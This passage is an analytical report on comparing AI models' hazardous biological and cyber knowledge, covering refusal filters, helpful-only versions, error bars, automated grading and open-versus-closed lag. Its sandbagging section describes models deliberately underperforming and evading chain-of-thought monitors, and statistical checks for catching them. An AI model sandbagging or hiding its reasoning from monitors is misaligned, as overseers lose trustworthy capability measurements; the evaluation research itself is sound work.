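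Most of the refusals by Anthropic's models in RefusalBench probably came from filters too. The graders attributed 2,218 of the 2,223 strict refusals to a safety policy, which suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case judgement. Weidener and Brkić also tested five models with four other sets of background instructions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three, with the largest effects when the instructions urged caution. A filter that works independently of the model's instructions would produce rates as stable as those of the Anthropic models.

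To rank models by what they know, evaluators should treat a filter block as a missing answer and, if the developer agrees, repeat the question with the filter off. They should read a refusal by the model itself before scoring it, in case it contains part of an answer. To rank models by what the public can obtain from them, evaluators should count both a block and a complete refusal as no help. Publishing the rates of blocks and refusals separately lets readers make either comparison.

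### How much refusals vary and drift

BioTIER gives the broadest picture of how models differ. It has 398 prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers and counted filter blocks as refusals.

Refusals of the high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates also varied widely among Anthropic's models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 refusing 41.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refusing 28.1%. GPT-OSS 120B refused 47.1%, the highest rate of any open-weight model tested. In November, Reflection AI reported 64.6% for its open-weight model, Beam, on the same prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. The harmless prompts it refused mostly bordered on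 dangerous topics.

RefusalBench found a similarly wide spread of refusal rates, from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the highest-risk prompts but also 91.5% of the harmless ones, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model is good at recognising danger. Grok 4.20's overall rate was only half as high, but it distinguished between the two far better, refusing 81.7% of the highest-risk prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

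The two benchmarks give very different refusal rates for Kimi K2.6. In BioTIER, it refused fewer than 30% of the high-risk prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. RefusalBench uses detailed protein-design requests, but that difference in prompts hardly seems enough to explain such a large gap on harmless questions. RefusalBench also reached some models through intermediary services and gave every model a background instruction, and either may be responsible. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't use a refusal rate from one benchmark to correct a score from another.

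Refusal rates can change between versions of a model. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused 75.0% of prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%. Nearly all of the increase was on harmless proteins, where refusals rose from about 33% to 76.6%. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had already refused all of the highest-risk prompts. On a biology test that counted refusals as wrong, Opus 4.7 could easily have looked less knowledgeable than its predecessors.

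They can also change while the model's name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four models on July 2, 2026, weeks after the first run, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, May | High-risk prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

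None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from a service-level filter in May, but almost all of them did in July. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the rise in the model's refusals to this change, and takes such shifts as evidence that developers adjust their safeguards after release. The rate at which each of the four models answered harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Scores on tests of more dangerous knowledge, such as HPCT, are therefore probably more prone to drift than scores on tests of routine laboratory methods.

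If a new filter raised a model's refusals on a knowledge test from zero to 28%, and the evaluator counted them as wrong, a score of 50% would fall to 36%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, that is a drop of about six points on the common scale, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Two equally knowledgeable models could therefore be six points apart only because the evaluator tested one before the filter was added and the other after. Testing both in the same week, and noting the date and the safeguards in force beside each score, would remove most of this error. These steps would not help with older results, because developers rarely publish when they change their filters.

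## How can knowledge be measured in a model that refuses or underperforms?

Every scoring rule relies on an assumption about refused questions, and evaluators can replace that assumption with evidence only by getting the missing answers. They can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, have the provider switch off its filters, ask milder questions, or use the model's internal probabilities to find its most likely answer. Not every evaluator can use every method on every model, so differences in scores can reflect the methods as well as the models' knowledge.

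### Helpful-only versions

Only the developer of a closed model can make a helpful-only version, which is one without the refusal training. Outsiders can test that version only if the developer shares it. SecureBio asks developers for versions without filters or safety training to measure what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, and it discloses which versions it received.

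Some abilities show up only when the helpful-only version of a model is tested. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological filters off, and the launch version still refused outright to work on evading DNA-synthesis screening. The helpful-only version set a new record on the same task. Because the launch version gave no answers to score, no scoring rule could have revealed this ability.

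A helpful-only version differs from the public model in more than its refusals, because its training differs and developers sometimes make it from an earlier snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model, gives results for both versions on three biological prediction tests. The helpful-only version did slightly better on virus entry into cells (0.45 against 0.42) and viral evolution (an error of 12.58 against 13.13), but slightly worse on mutations in a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). These differences may be noise, but they give no reason to treat a helpful-only score as an upper limit on the public model's performance.

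Some reluctance can also remain in a helpful-only version of a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions. Its expert testers also encountered over-optimistic plans and guessed figures, and Anthropic thinks the helpful-only version may be more prone to these faults than the public one.

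Developers differ in which version's score they publish. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score on each test from several snapshots, including a helpful-only one. For Mythos 5.1, it took several scores on tests about known biological weapons from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final version. (Elsewhere in the same system card, it states that every evaluation used the final snapshot, so it is unclear which version some of the scores describe.)

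Taking the highest score among a model's snapshots makes sense for a company looking for the worst case, but it biases a ranking. Suppose three equally able snapshots take a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the three scores will average about 1.7 points above the snapshots' true level, while a rival model tested once will, on average, score at its true level.

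### Counting refusals as successes

When OpenAI tested whether Astra could help novices, it counted refusals as successes to get an upper limit on the model's score. The column that excludes refusals is calculated from the previous two columns, assuming that refused questions had been scored as zero.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | Refusals dropped | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
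| VCT | 55.8% | 63.1% | about 60% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | about 43% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | about 86% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | about 57% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge test is the only one on which the choice of rule decides whether Astra crosses the threshold. Astra got 38 questions right and six wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. To reach 80%, it would have needed to get ten of those 16 right. It probably would have, given how well it did on the rest, and a helpful-only run could have shown whether it did.

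This rule is suitably cautious for a developer checking a model against its own threshold, but in a ranking it makes a model look more knowledgeable the more it refuses. OpenAI attributed some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than to new capability. OpenAI calls these scores "refusal-adjusted", which is easy to confuse with SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores. SecureBio's figure for Astra on VCT was 57.8%, one of three published scores for the model on that test, which range from 55.8% to 63.1%.

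### Filters off, and unequal access

A provider can also switch off its filters for an evaluator without changing the model. The model can still refuse, and may refuse more often, because it receives requests that a filter would have stopped. *BioSecBench-Refusal* reports that models working through a task sometimes identified deeper hazards when no filter had blocked the task first.

An outside evaluator may get this access to one model but not another. SecureBio compared how often GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 refused harmful prompts, with filters off for GPT-5.5 and on for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 refused more often, but SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once deployed.

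GPT-5.6 Sol's record on the screening task similarly doesn't show that it knows more about the task than other leading models, because those models refused it with their safeguards on. Comparing helpful-only versions is fairer. On SecureBio's screening test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.728 and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 0.726, which is practically a tie. Both models come from OpenAI, however, and extending the comparison to other companies would require access to their helpful-only versions too.

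An evaluator with access only to the public service may be testing a different model from the one intended. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5, with restricted access, has the relevant safeguards lifted. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, when a safeguard stops a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers it instead. A test of Fable 5 on hazardous biology may therefore measure what Opus 5 knows.

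The total score might not reveal the swap, because the two models score similarly on VCT. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on Anthropic's older implementation of the test, while on the updated one Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. The difference is clearer on long projects. In a small trial, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 of the protein designs in its assignment, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. Evaluators therefore need to record which model answered each question. They also need to record the date, because Anthropic later loosened the biology safeguards and says that the number of swaps fell by about 85%.

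If the evaluator can't get equal access to both models, the safest comparison is between their public services. It shows what the public can obtain from each service, but not which model has more hazardous knowledge.

People with the right skills can remove refusal training from an open-weight model, so its score without refusals matters most. This is why OpenAI studied the worst case for its own open-weight models. For a closed model, both scores matter, because the score with safeguards on shows what most users can get and the helpful-only score shows what someone could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. Comparing an open model's score with refusals against a closed model's helpful-only score would make the open model look further behind than it is.

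### Questions mild enough to answer

A tester can leave all the safeguards on and ask questions mild enough not to trigger them. Anyone can do this through any service, without the developer's help. WMDP and VCT both work partly this way, since they leave out the most hazardous material.

Whether a question is mild enough to get an answer depends on the model. Claude Opus 4 refused over half of MBCT's routine laboratory questions, while GPT-5.5 refused none. A set of questions that every model will answer may have to be so harmless that it measures little more than knowledge of general biology.

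OpenAI also uses substitutes for expert-level work. Its newer tests concern a well-studied human protein, viruses that infect bacteria, and laboratory viruses that cannot reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests are less directly relevant to threats than the problems they replace. It also had difficulty deciding what score should cause concern, and based its preliminary thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

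A substitute is more useful the more closely its scores follow scores on the hazardous material. If both sets of scores are normally distributed across models, a substitute with a correlation of 0.8 ranks a random pair of models correctly about 80% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.6 does so about 70% of the time. The correlation is likely to be lowest when only some developers have filtered hazardous material out of their training data, because the substitute then ranks models trained on filtered data too high.

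Evaluators could check this by giving both kinds of test to several helpful-only models. They would need developers' help, but afterwards anyone could use the mild test with a better idea of its error.

### Answer probabilities

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read the probabilities of the letters A to D without letting the model write anything. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to words that begin a refusal, 6% to B and 4% to the other three letters combined. B has 60% of the probability among the four letters, so the evaluator records B as the model's answer, even though the model would probably refuse if asked normally.

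Anyone can read the probabilities of the answer letters from an open-weight model, but outsiders can read them from a closed model only if the provider's service reveals them. The method doesn't remove the refusal training, which may have changed how the model ranks the letters as well as how likely it is to refuse. The method also suits tests with one correct option much better than rubric-graded questions or agentic tasks.

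A test based on answer probabilities is biased mainly because the model can't reason in writing before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems without allowing written reasoning, and measured how long a person would take on problems that each model solves half the time. OpenAI reports results of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure. A probability-based test could therefore show a large gap between two models that would score much the same if both could write out their reasoning. Comparing an open model's score from probabilities with a closed model's score from written answers would also put the open model at a disadvantage.

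### Sandbagging

Refusals at least show that an answer is missing. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, produces wrong answers that look like ignorance.

To measure how large the effect can be, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. After correcting for guessing, this is a drop of about ten ability points on a scale with a slope of 0.1.

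OpenAI then had a monitor look for signs of sandbagging in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When the instructions also told the models to evade detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's errors on WMDP, whatever the instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

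Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of another model and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a company passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This kind of check works only if signs of these behaviors are visible in the text, and OpenAI's results make that doubtful for newer models.

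### Improbable patterns of answers

Another approach is to ignore the reasoning and look at which questions a model gets wrong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in their study of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

They began by working out how many separate traits the benchmarks measure. Among the 134 models with complete data, three traits explained 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for one. They named the traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, the last of which came mainly from one general test of harmful requests and one about health. Stricter models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm and only 0.01 with truthfulness, so how often a model refuses gives almost no clue to how truthful its answers are. This is the evidence for giving willingness its own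 entry in a profile, although none of the eight benchmarks measures hazardous knowledge. (The case for at least two traits is stronger than the case for exactly three.)

To look for sandbagging, they used the two-parameter formula to calculate how probable each model's pattern of answers was. Suppose a model has a 95%, 80%, 20% and 5% chance of answering four questions correctly. The probability that it gets the two easy ones right and the two hard ones wrong is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 58%. The probability of the reverse pattern is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01%. Both patterns score two out of four, but the second should make an evaluator suspect sandbagging.

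The full statistic compares the logarithm of that probability with what the formula predicts:

l_z = (actual log-probability − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

A strongly negative value means that the answers fit the model's estimated ability unusually poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 10% by flagging any run that scored −0.87 or lower, as 10% of 171 ordinary models did.

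They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so "sandbagging" here meant refusing too much rather than hiding knowledge. Some models received this instruction for every question. In the selective versions, it applied only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The check caught at least 80% of selective runs under each of three wordings, but each condition had only 10 or 11 runs. The lowest figure was eight out of ten, so the true rate could plausibly range from about 45% to 97%.

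A flag is also weaker evidence than these rates suggest. If five models in 100 sandbag selectively and the check detects 90% of them, it flags four or five sandbaggers and nine or ten of the 95 honest models. About two-thirds of the flags would then be false, so a flag is a reason to examine a model more closely rather than to penalize its developer.

The check caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every question. The formula depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, so one set of answers cannot distinguish a model that lowers its performance evenly from an honest model of lower ability.

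Comparing a model's score with its own earlier score can detect uniform underperformance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and compared it with an earlier estimate for the same model. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, and using both checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. But a newly trained model has no earlier score, and its predecessor's score is a poor substitute because ability normally changes between versions. The comparison would also miss a model that had always underperformed, because its new score would match its earlier one.

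Past answers can also reveal that a service has switched models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 500 answers from each of 16 services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's results on a truthfulness test differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions, whereas ordinary variation would explain about 2%. An evaluator with earlier answers from both Fable 5 and Opus 5 might be able to detect a handover between them in the same way.

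An improbable pattern of answers on a test of hazardous knowledge would not prove sandbagging, because a model trained on filtered data would also miss easy questions on the removed topics and answer harder ones elsewhere. Checking for such patterns also requires reliable estimates of each question's difficulty and slope, which few biology tests have.

### Why prompted cases may be misleading

A model that follows an instruction to underperform on one topic leaves an obvious gap in its answers. A model that had learned to underperform might miss mostly hard questions, which would look like a real lack of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to vary their behaviour to be harder to detect than the models they prompted.

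An earlier experiment supports this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' answers and internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that underperformed.

These models underperformed because people had trained them to, and there is little evidence that models sandbag without such training. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 underperformed on some harmful tasks, apparently without anyone telling it to. Neither observation shows that a model deliberately lowered its score on a knowledge test. METR also argued that ordinary pre-release testing cannot show whether further training is only making models better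 at evading monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The most practical remedy is to train every model on a correct demonstration of the task before comparing scores, so evaluators don't need to identify the sandbaggers. In the auditing game, training on a single demonstration consistently restored the sandbaggers' performance, while changing the prompt did not do so reliably. The training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a ranking, because all the models are compared after the same training. Evaluators can train open-weight models themselves, but for a closed model they need the developer to run the training or give them access to do it.

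## When is a gap between two models real?

Two models can get different scores without differing in knowledge, even if neither refuses or underperforms. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The choice of questions also involves luck, because another equally good set might favor the other model. The test conditions may also differ, for instance if one model has longer to reason or a more lenient grader. Repeating the test reduces the error from random answers, and adding questions reduces the error from the choice of questions, but neither corrects for unequal conditions.

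Random variation in a model's answers can be enough to produce a misleading gap between two models. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### What the ±0.3 on the virology test covers

SecureBio published GPT-5.5's score on the original VCT as 52.0% ± 0.3%. If that were the whole margin of error, a model that scored 50% would clearly know less virology. But the score also has an error that depends on the number of questions. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the one an endless supply of similar questions would give:

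standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 0.52 on 322 questions, the standard error is about 0.028, or 2.8 points, which is nine times the published figure. The choice of questions can contribute at most this much, because this standard error also includes the randomness of a single run.

SecureBio's report doesn't define its ± figures, but they almost certainly describe variation between runs. SecureBio ran VCT at least ten times, and Liu and colleagues, most of them also from SecureBio, label the ± figures for ABC-Bench as standard errors over ten runs. The figures for SecureBio's other tests give stronger evidence. GPT-5.5's score on HPCT has a margin of only ±0.2, even though the test has just 100 questions. If the margins included uncertainty from the choice of questions, HPCT's margin would be larger than VCT's and could be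 as high as 4.8 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two errors combine:

variance of the score = (V_questions + V_runs / K) / n

V_questions is how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, V_runs is how much its results vary on the same question, and K is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term. If ±0.3 is the standard error of an average over ten runs, a single run typically varies by 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95 points. The choice of questions then accounts for the remaining √(2.8² − 0.95²), or about 2.6 points. Ten runs therefore reduced GPT-5.5's total error only from 2.8 points to 2.6, and a thousand runs would hardly reduce it further. The 95% interval for its score is about 47% to 57%.

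The ±0.3 margin would be right if only those 322 questions mattered. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test with public questions as an example of such a case. VCT's questions represent a much larger body of practical virology, so the larger error applies. Even that may be too small, because VCT's writers did not choose their questions at random, and no formula can account for the topics they left out.

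Related questions increase a score's standard error. Miller allowed for this on three reading and mathematics tests and found standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large as the simple formula gives. If a model got either all or none of the questions right in each of WCB's 46 scenarios, the standard error for a score of 53% would rise from about 5 points to over 7. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too low, so the correct values would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

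Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to make repeated runs agree. On a true-or-false test, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. The runs then look consistent, but the score depends more on which questions the test includes.

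### Comparing the same questions

When two models are tested on the same questions, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels in the difference between their scores, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. A ranking can therefore be reliable even when each score has an interval ten points wide.

Suppose model A gets 167 of VCT's 322 questions right (51.9%) and model B gets 154 (47.8%). From the totals alone, the standard error of the four-point gap is about 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from B leading by 3.7 points to A leading by 11.8. Now suppose the evaluator also has the result for each question:

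| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 145 | 9 |
| B wrong | 22 | 146 |

The models differ on only 31 questions, and A is right on 22 of them. The standard error of the gap falls to 1.7 points, and the interval for A's lead now runs from 0.7 to 7.4 points. A probably does have more of the knowledge that VCT covers.

The models could also have the same totals but disagree on many more questions. If only A were right on 57 questions and only B on 44, A would still lead by 13 questions, but the standard error would be 3.1 points and the lead could easily be luck. The published totals alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

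The general formula for the gap is:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation measures how much the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. It is about 0.8 in the table above. If the correlation is 0.5 and the two models have equal standard errors, the gap has that same standard error. Wang found that this is a good rule of thumb for many tests when each model answers each question once.

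Repeated runs are much more useful when two models are compared question by question. Both models face the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions cancels, and repeated runs reduce the randomness that remains. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, comparing single-run totals gives a standard error of 6 points. Either pairing the questions or averaging many runs lowers it to 4. Doing both lowers it to 1 or 2, which reduces the smallest gap that passes the usual 95% test from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

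Under Wang's rule of thumb, two models that each took the full VCT once would need to score about 5.5 points apart for the gap to count as real. The threshold rises to about 9.5 points on the 107 text-only questions that Reflection AI used, though averaging over several runs would lower it. GLM-5.2 led Beam by 4.4 points on those questions, or about five questions, so its first place is weak evidence that it knows more virology than Beam. Reflection AI's list of 13 models contains 78 pairs, and even if all 13 models were equally able, about four pairs would pass a 95% test by chance.

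Outsiders can rarely make the paired comparison. SecureBio reports only overall statistics for its private tests, so that developers can't work out which tasks to train for. But it could publish the average difference between two models' scores and its standard error without revealing anything about individual questions.

### Conditions that move a score

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, is one of the easiest conditions to overlook. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on VCT at the "xhigh" setting. Liu and colleagues used the most effort each developer allowed: "xhigh" for GPT-5.4, "high" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "max" for Claude Opus 4.6 and a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens for Claude Opus 4. These settings don't represent equal amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company instead runs safety tests, such as those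 for disallowed content, at the lowest setting to reflect typical use.

A cap on total tokens has a similar effect, since a model that reaches it before submitting an answer fails for lack of tokens. The number of attempts also has this effect. Beam, for example, jumped in rank when it was given a best-of-three score.

Hacking and programming tests give the clearest evidence that changing a model's settings can affect its score more than switching to another model. R&D World reported OpenAI's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 88.0%. In "ultra mode", which divides the work among several copies of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.9%, a gain of 3.1 points and almost four times the gap between the two models. But Wang counts fewer than 100 tasks in Terminal-Bench, so that 0.8-point gap is less than one task.

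In April 2026, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on WCB, a biology test, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 once refusals were left out. In June, SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68% on the same test, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. That rise of about six points is larger than the April gaps of three to four points between GPT-5.5 and the other two models, and about ten times the published margin of ±0.6. Dropping the refused questions could raise the April score only to about 56%. The rest of the rise may come from differences between the pre-release and released versions, the harness or the grading, but SecureBio's summary doesn't separate them.

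The harness does not always affect a model's score. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on WCB both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as agents. That makes sense because WCB tests written answers. Performance on agentic tasks depends much more on the harness, so LatchBio, a biology software company, ranks combinations of model and harness on its BioSecBench-Function test. On one measure, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest pass rate, 50.3%. On another, which counts refusals as failures, Grok 4.6 in Grok Build came first with 44.1%. Neither result shows which model would lead if both used the same harness.

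Tools and images can change what a test measures. With web search, a score reflects what the system can find as well as what the model knows. A low score on the full VCT may reflect poor reading of photographs rather than weak knowledge of virology, and a model that accepts only text can't take the full test. Evaluators can compare such a model with others on the text-only questions, as Justen did, but using fewer questions makes the standard error larger.

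Agentic tests also need a rule for handling cheating. METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, and said the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, the result was about 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider this figure reliable.

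### Who marks the answers

A program can mark VCT against an answer key, but marking open-ended tests such as WCB requires judgement. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model instead.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues tested this approach at RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025). Eleven models wrote step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques, and an automated grader scored the instructions against rubrics. In preliminary checks, the grader performed as well as human experts. Persaud and colleagues concluded that automated testing may be feasible, but that they needed a more rigorous study to be sure. They also wanted to make the rubrics clearer and improve how the rubrics handled the order of steps. The rubric can matter as much as the grader, because a capable model can look weak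 if the rubric rejects a correct quantity for being in different units.

A grader can agree with experts on average and still rank models incorrectly. If it scores every model three points too low, the order doesn't change, but if it scores only one developer's models three points too high, the order can reverse. Adding questions or runs doesn't remove this bias, nor does comparing the models question by question.

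The evidence on such favouritism is mixed. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of responding to cyberattacks, used graders from three model families. The GPT grader was the strictest, but all three ranked the models in the same order, and none noticeably favoured its own family. The graders' scores correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), however, a grader matched human raters more closely on Claude's outputs than on GPT's. An evaluator should therefore check the grader's agreement with human raters separately for each family, using answers from the test being graded.

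*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between human and automated graders rose by about 20 percentage points when each criterion had two possible grades instead of three. Automated graders can also refuse to score a response. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to score 12 of the sampled responses. On a hazardous-knowledge test, the ungraded answers would probably be the most detailed and dangerous, so leaving them out could hide the knowledge the test was meant to find.

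### The same settings or the best ones

An evaluator can give every model identical settings or look for the settings that suit each model best. Identical settings show which model does better in one set-up. They are useful for a common scale or a chart of progress over time, because a change of harness could otherwise look like a change in knowledge. SecureBio uses identical settings on its public dashboard, and Epoch AI has called for testing infrastructure that makes scores comparable in this way.

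Identical settings can still be unfair. A harness built around one developer's models may work better for those models than for others, and a token limit that is high enough for a concise model may cut off one that reasons at length.

Testing each model at its best settings shows how much a determined user could get from it, which a developer needs to know when checking a safety threshold. But the result also depends on how hard the evaluator searched for those settings. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness and gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol. If another developer offers no such help, its model may score lower for that reason alone. Reporting only the best of many configurations also inflates the score through luck, as does reporting only the best of several snapshots of one model. A fairer method is to give each model the same time and money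 for tuning, choose its settings on practice questions, and then score it on different ones.

The best default for ranking models by knowledge is probably to test them all at identical settings with a generous budget, and to report a second score for each model at its own best settings. If both sets of scores give the same order, that order probably doesn't depend on the set-up. If the orders differ, both can be correct, and readers need to know which one applies. SecureBio's pre-release assessments use settings close to those developers will use in deployment, so even two SecureBio scores may not belong in the same ranking.

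### What a published comparison must state

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. It covers reports on individual models, and its requirements include the model version, active safeguards, number of runs and checks on automated graders. A comparison needs the same details for every model, plus some about the gaps between them:

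- **Model and date:** the exact version of each model and when the evaluator tested it. In August 2026, OpenAI was running two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in different products.
- **Questions:** the version of the test, the number of questions, whether they include images, and how many share a scenario.
- **Settings:** the reasoning effort, token limit, tools, harness and number of attempts, and how much tuning each model received.
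- **Safeguards and scoring:** which safeguards were on, whether access was equal, and how the evaluator scored refusals and cheating.
- **Grading:** who or what marked the answers, whether every model had the same grader, and how well it agreed with experts for each model family.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of runs, what every ± figure covers, and the question-by-question difference between each pair of models, with its standard error.

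Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive ones to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about them.

If the difference between two models is within its margin of error, the comparison should show their order as unresolved. A single ranked list can't always show this neatly, because model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A clearly scores higher than C. A table comparing each pair of models can show all three results.

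## How far apart are open and closed models?

Government institutes have used much of their comparative testing to measure how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. They report this as either a gap in scores or a lag in months. The lags they published in 2026 range from four to eight months, and most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and the method of converting scores into dates.

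### Kimi K3 against the leading American models

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before its weights were due to become public. They compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were off.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to taking full control of the target. The leading American models took full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 scored 32% without doing so in any.

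The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack but not how often it would. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

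The institutes then placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's Elo-like scale, where it had the widest interval of any model. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so the estimate rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models had results from more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

As a rough estimate, if ExploitBench were 41 pass-or-fail tasks of equal difficulty, a score of 32% would have a 95% interval of about 115 points in either direction, enough to change a model's odds of success by a factor of two. Adding the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive, another of CAISI's hacking tests, would cut that to about 40 points. ExploitBench's partial credit makes the real interval narrower, but its tasks all concern one piece of software, which widens it. Even a narrow interval would not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is much better or worse at kinds of hacking that ExploitBench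 leaves out.

### Turning a score into months

The joint assessment gave no lag in months. To calculate one, an analyst needs the open model's score and a dated list of closed models' scores on the same scale. The simplest version of the rule comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

lag = D − T

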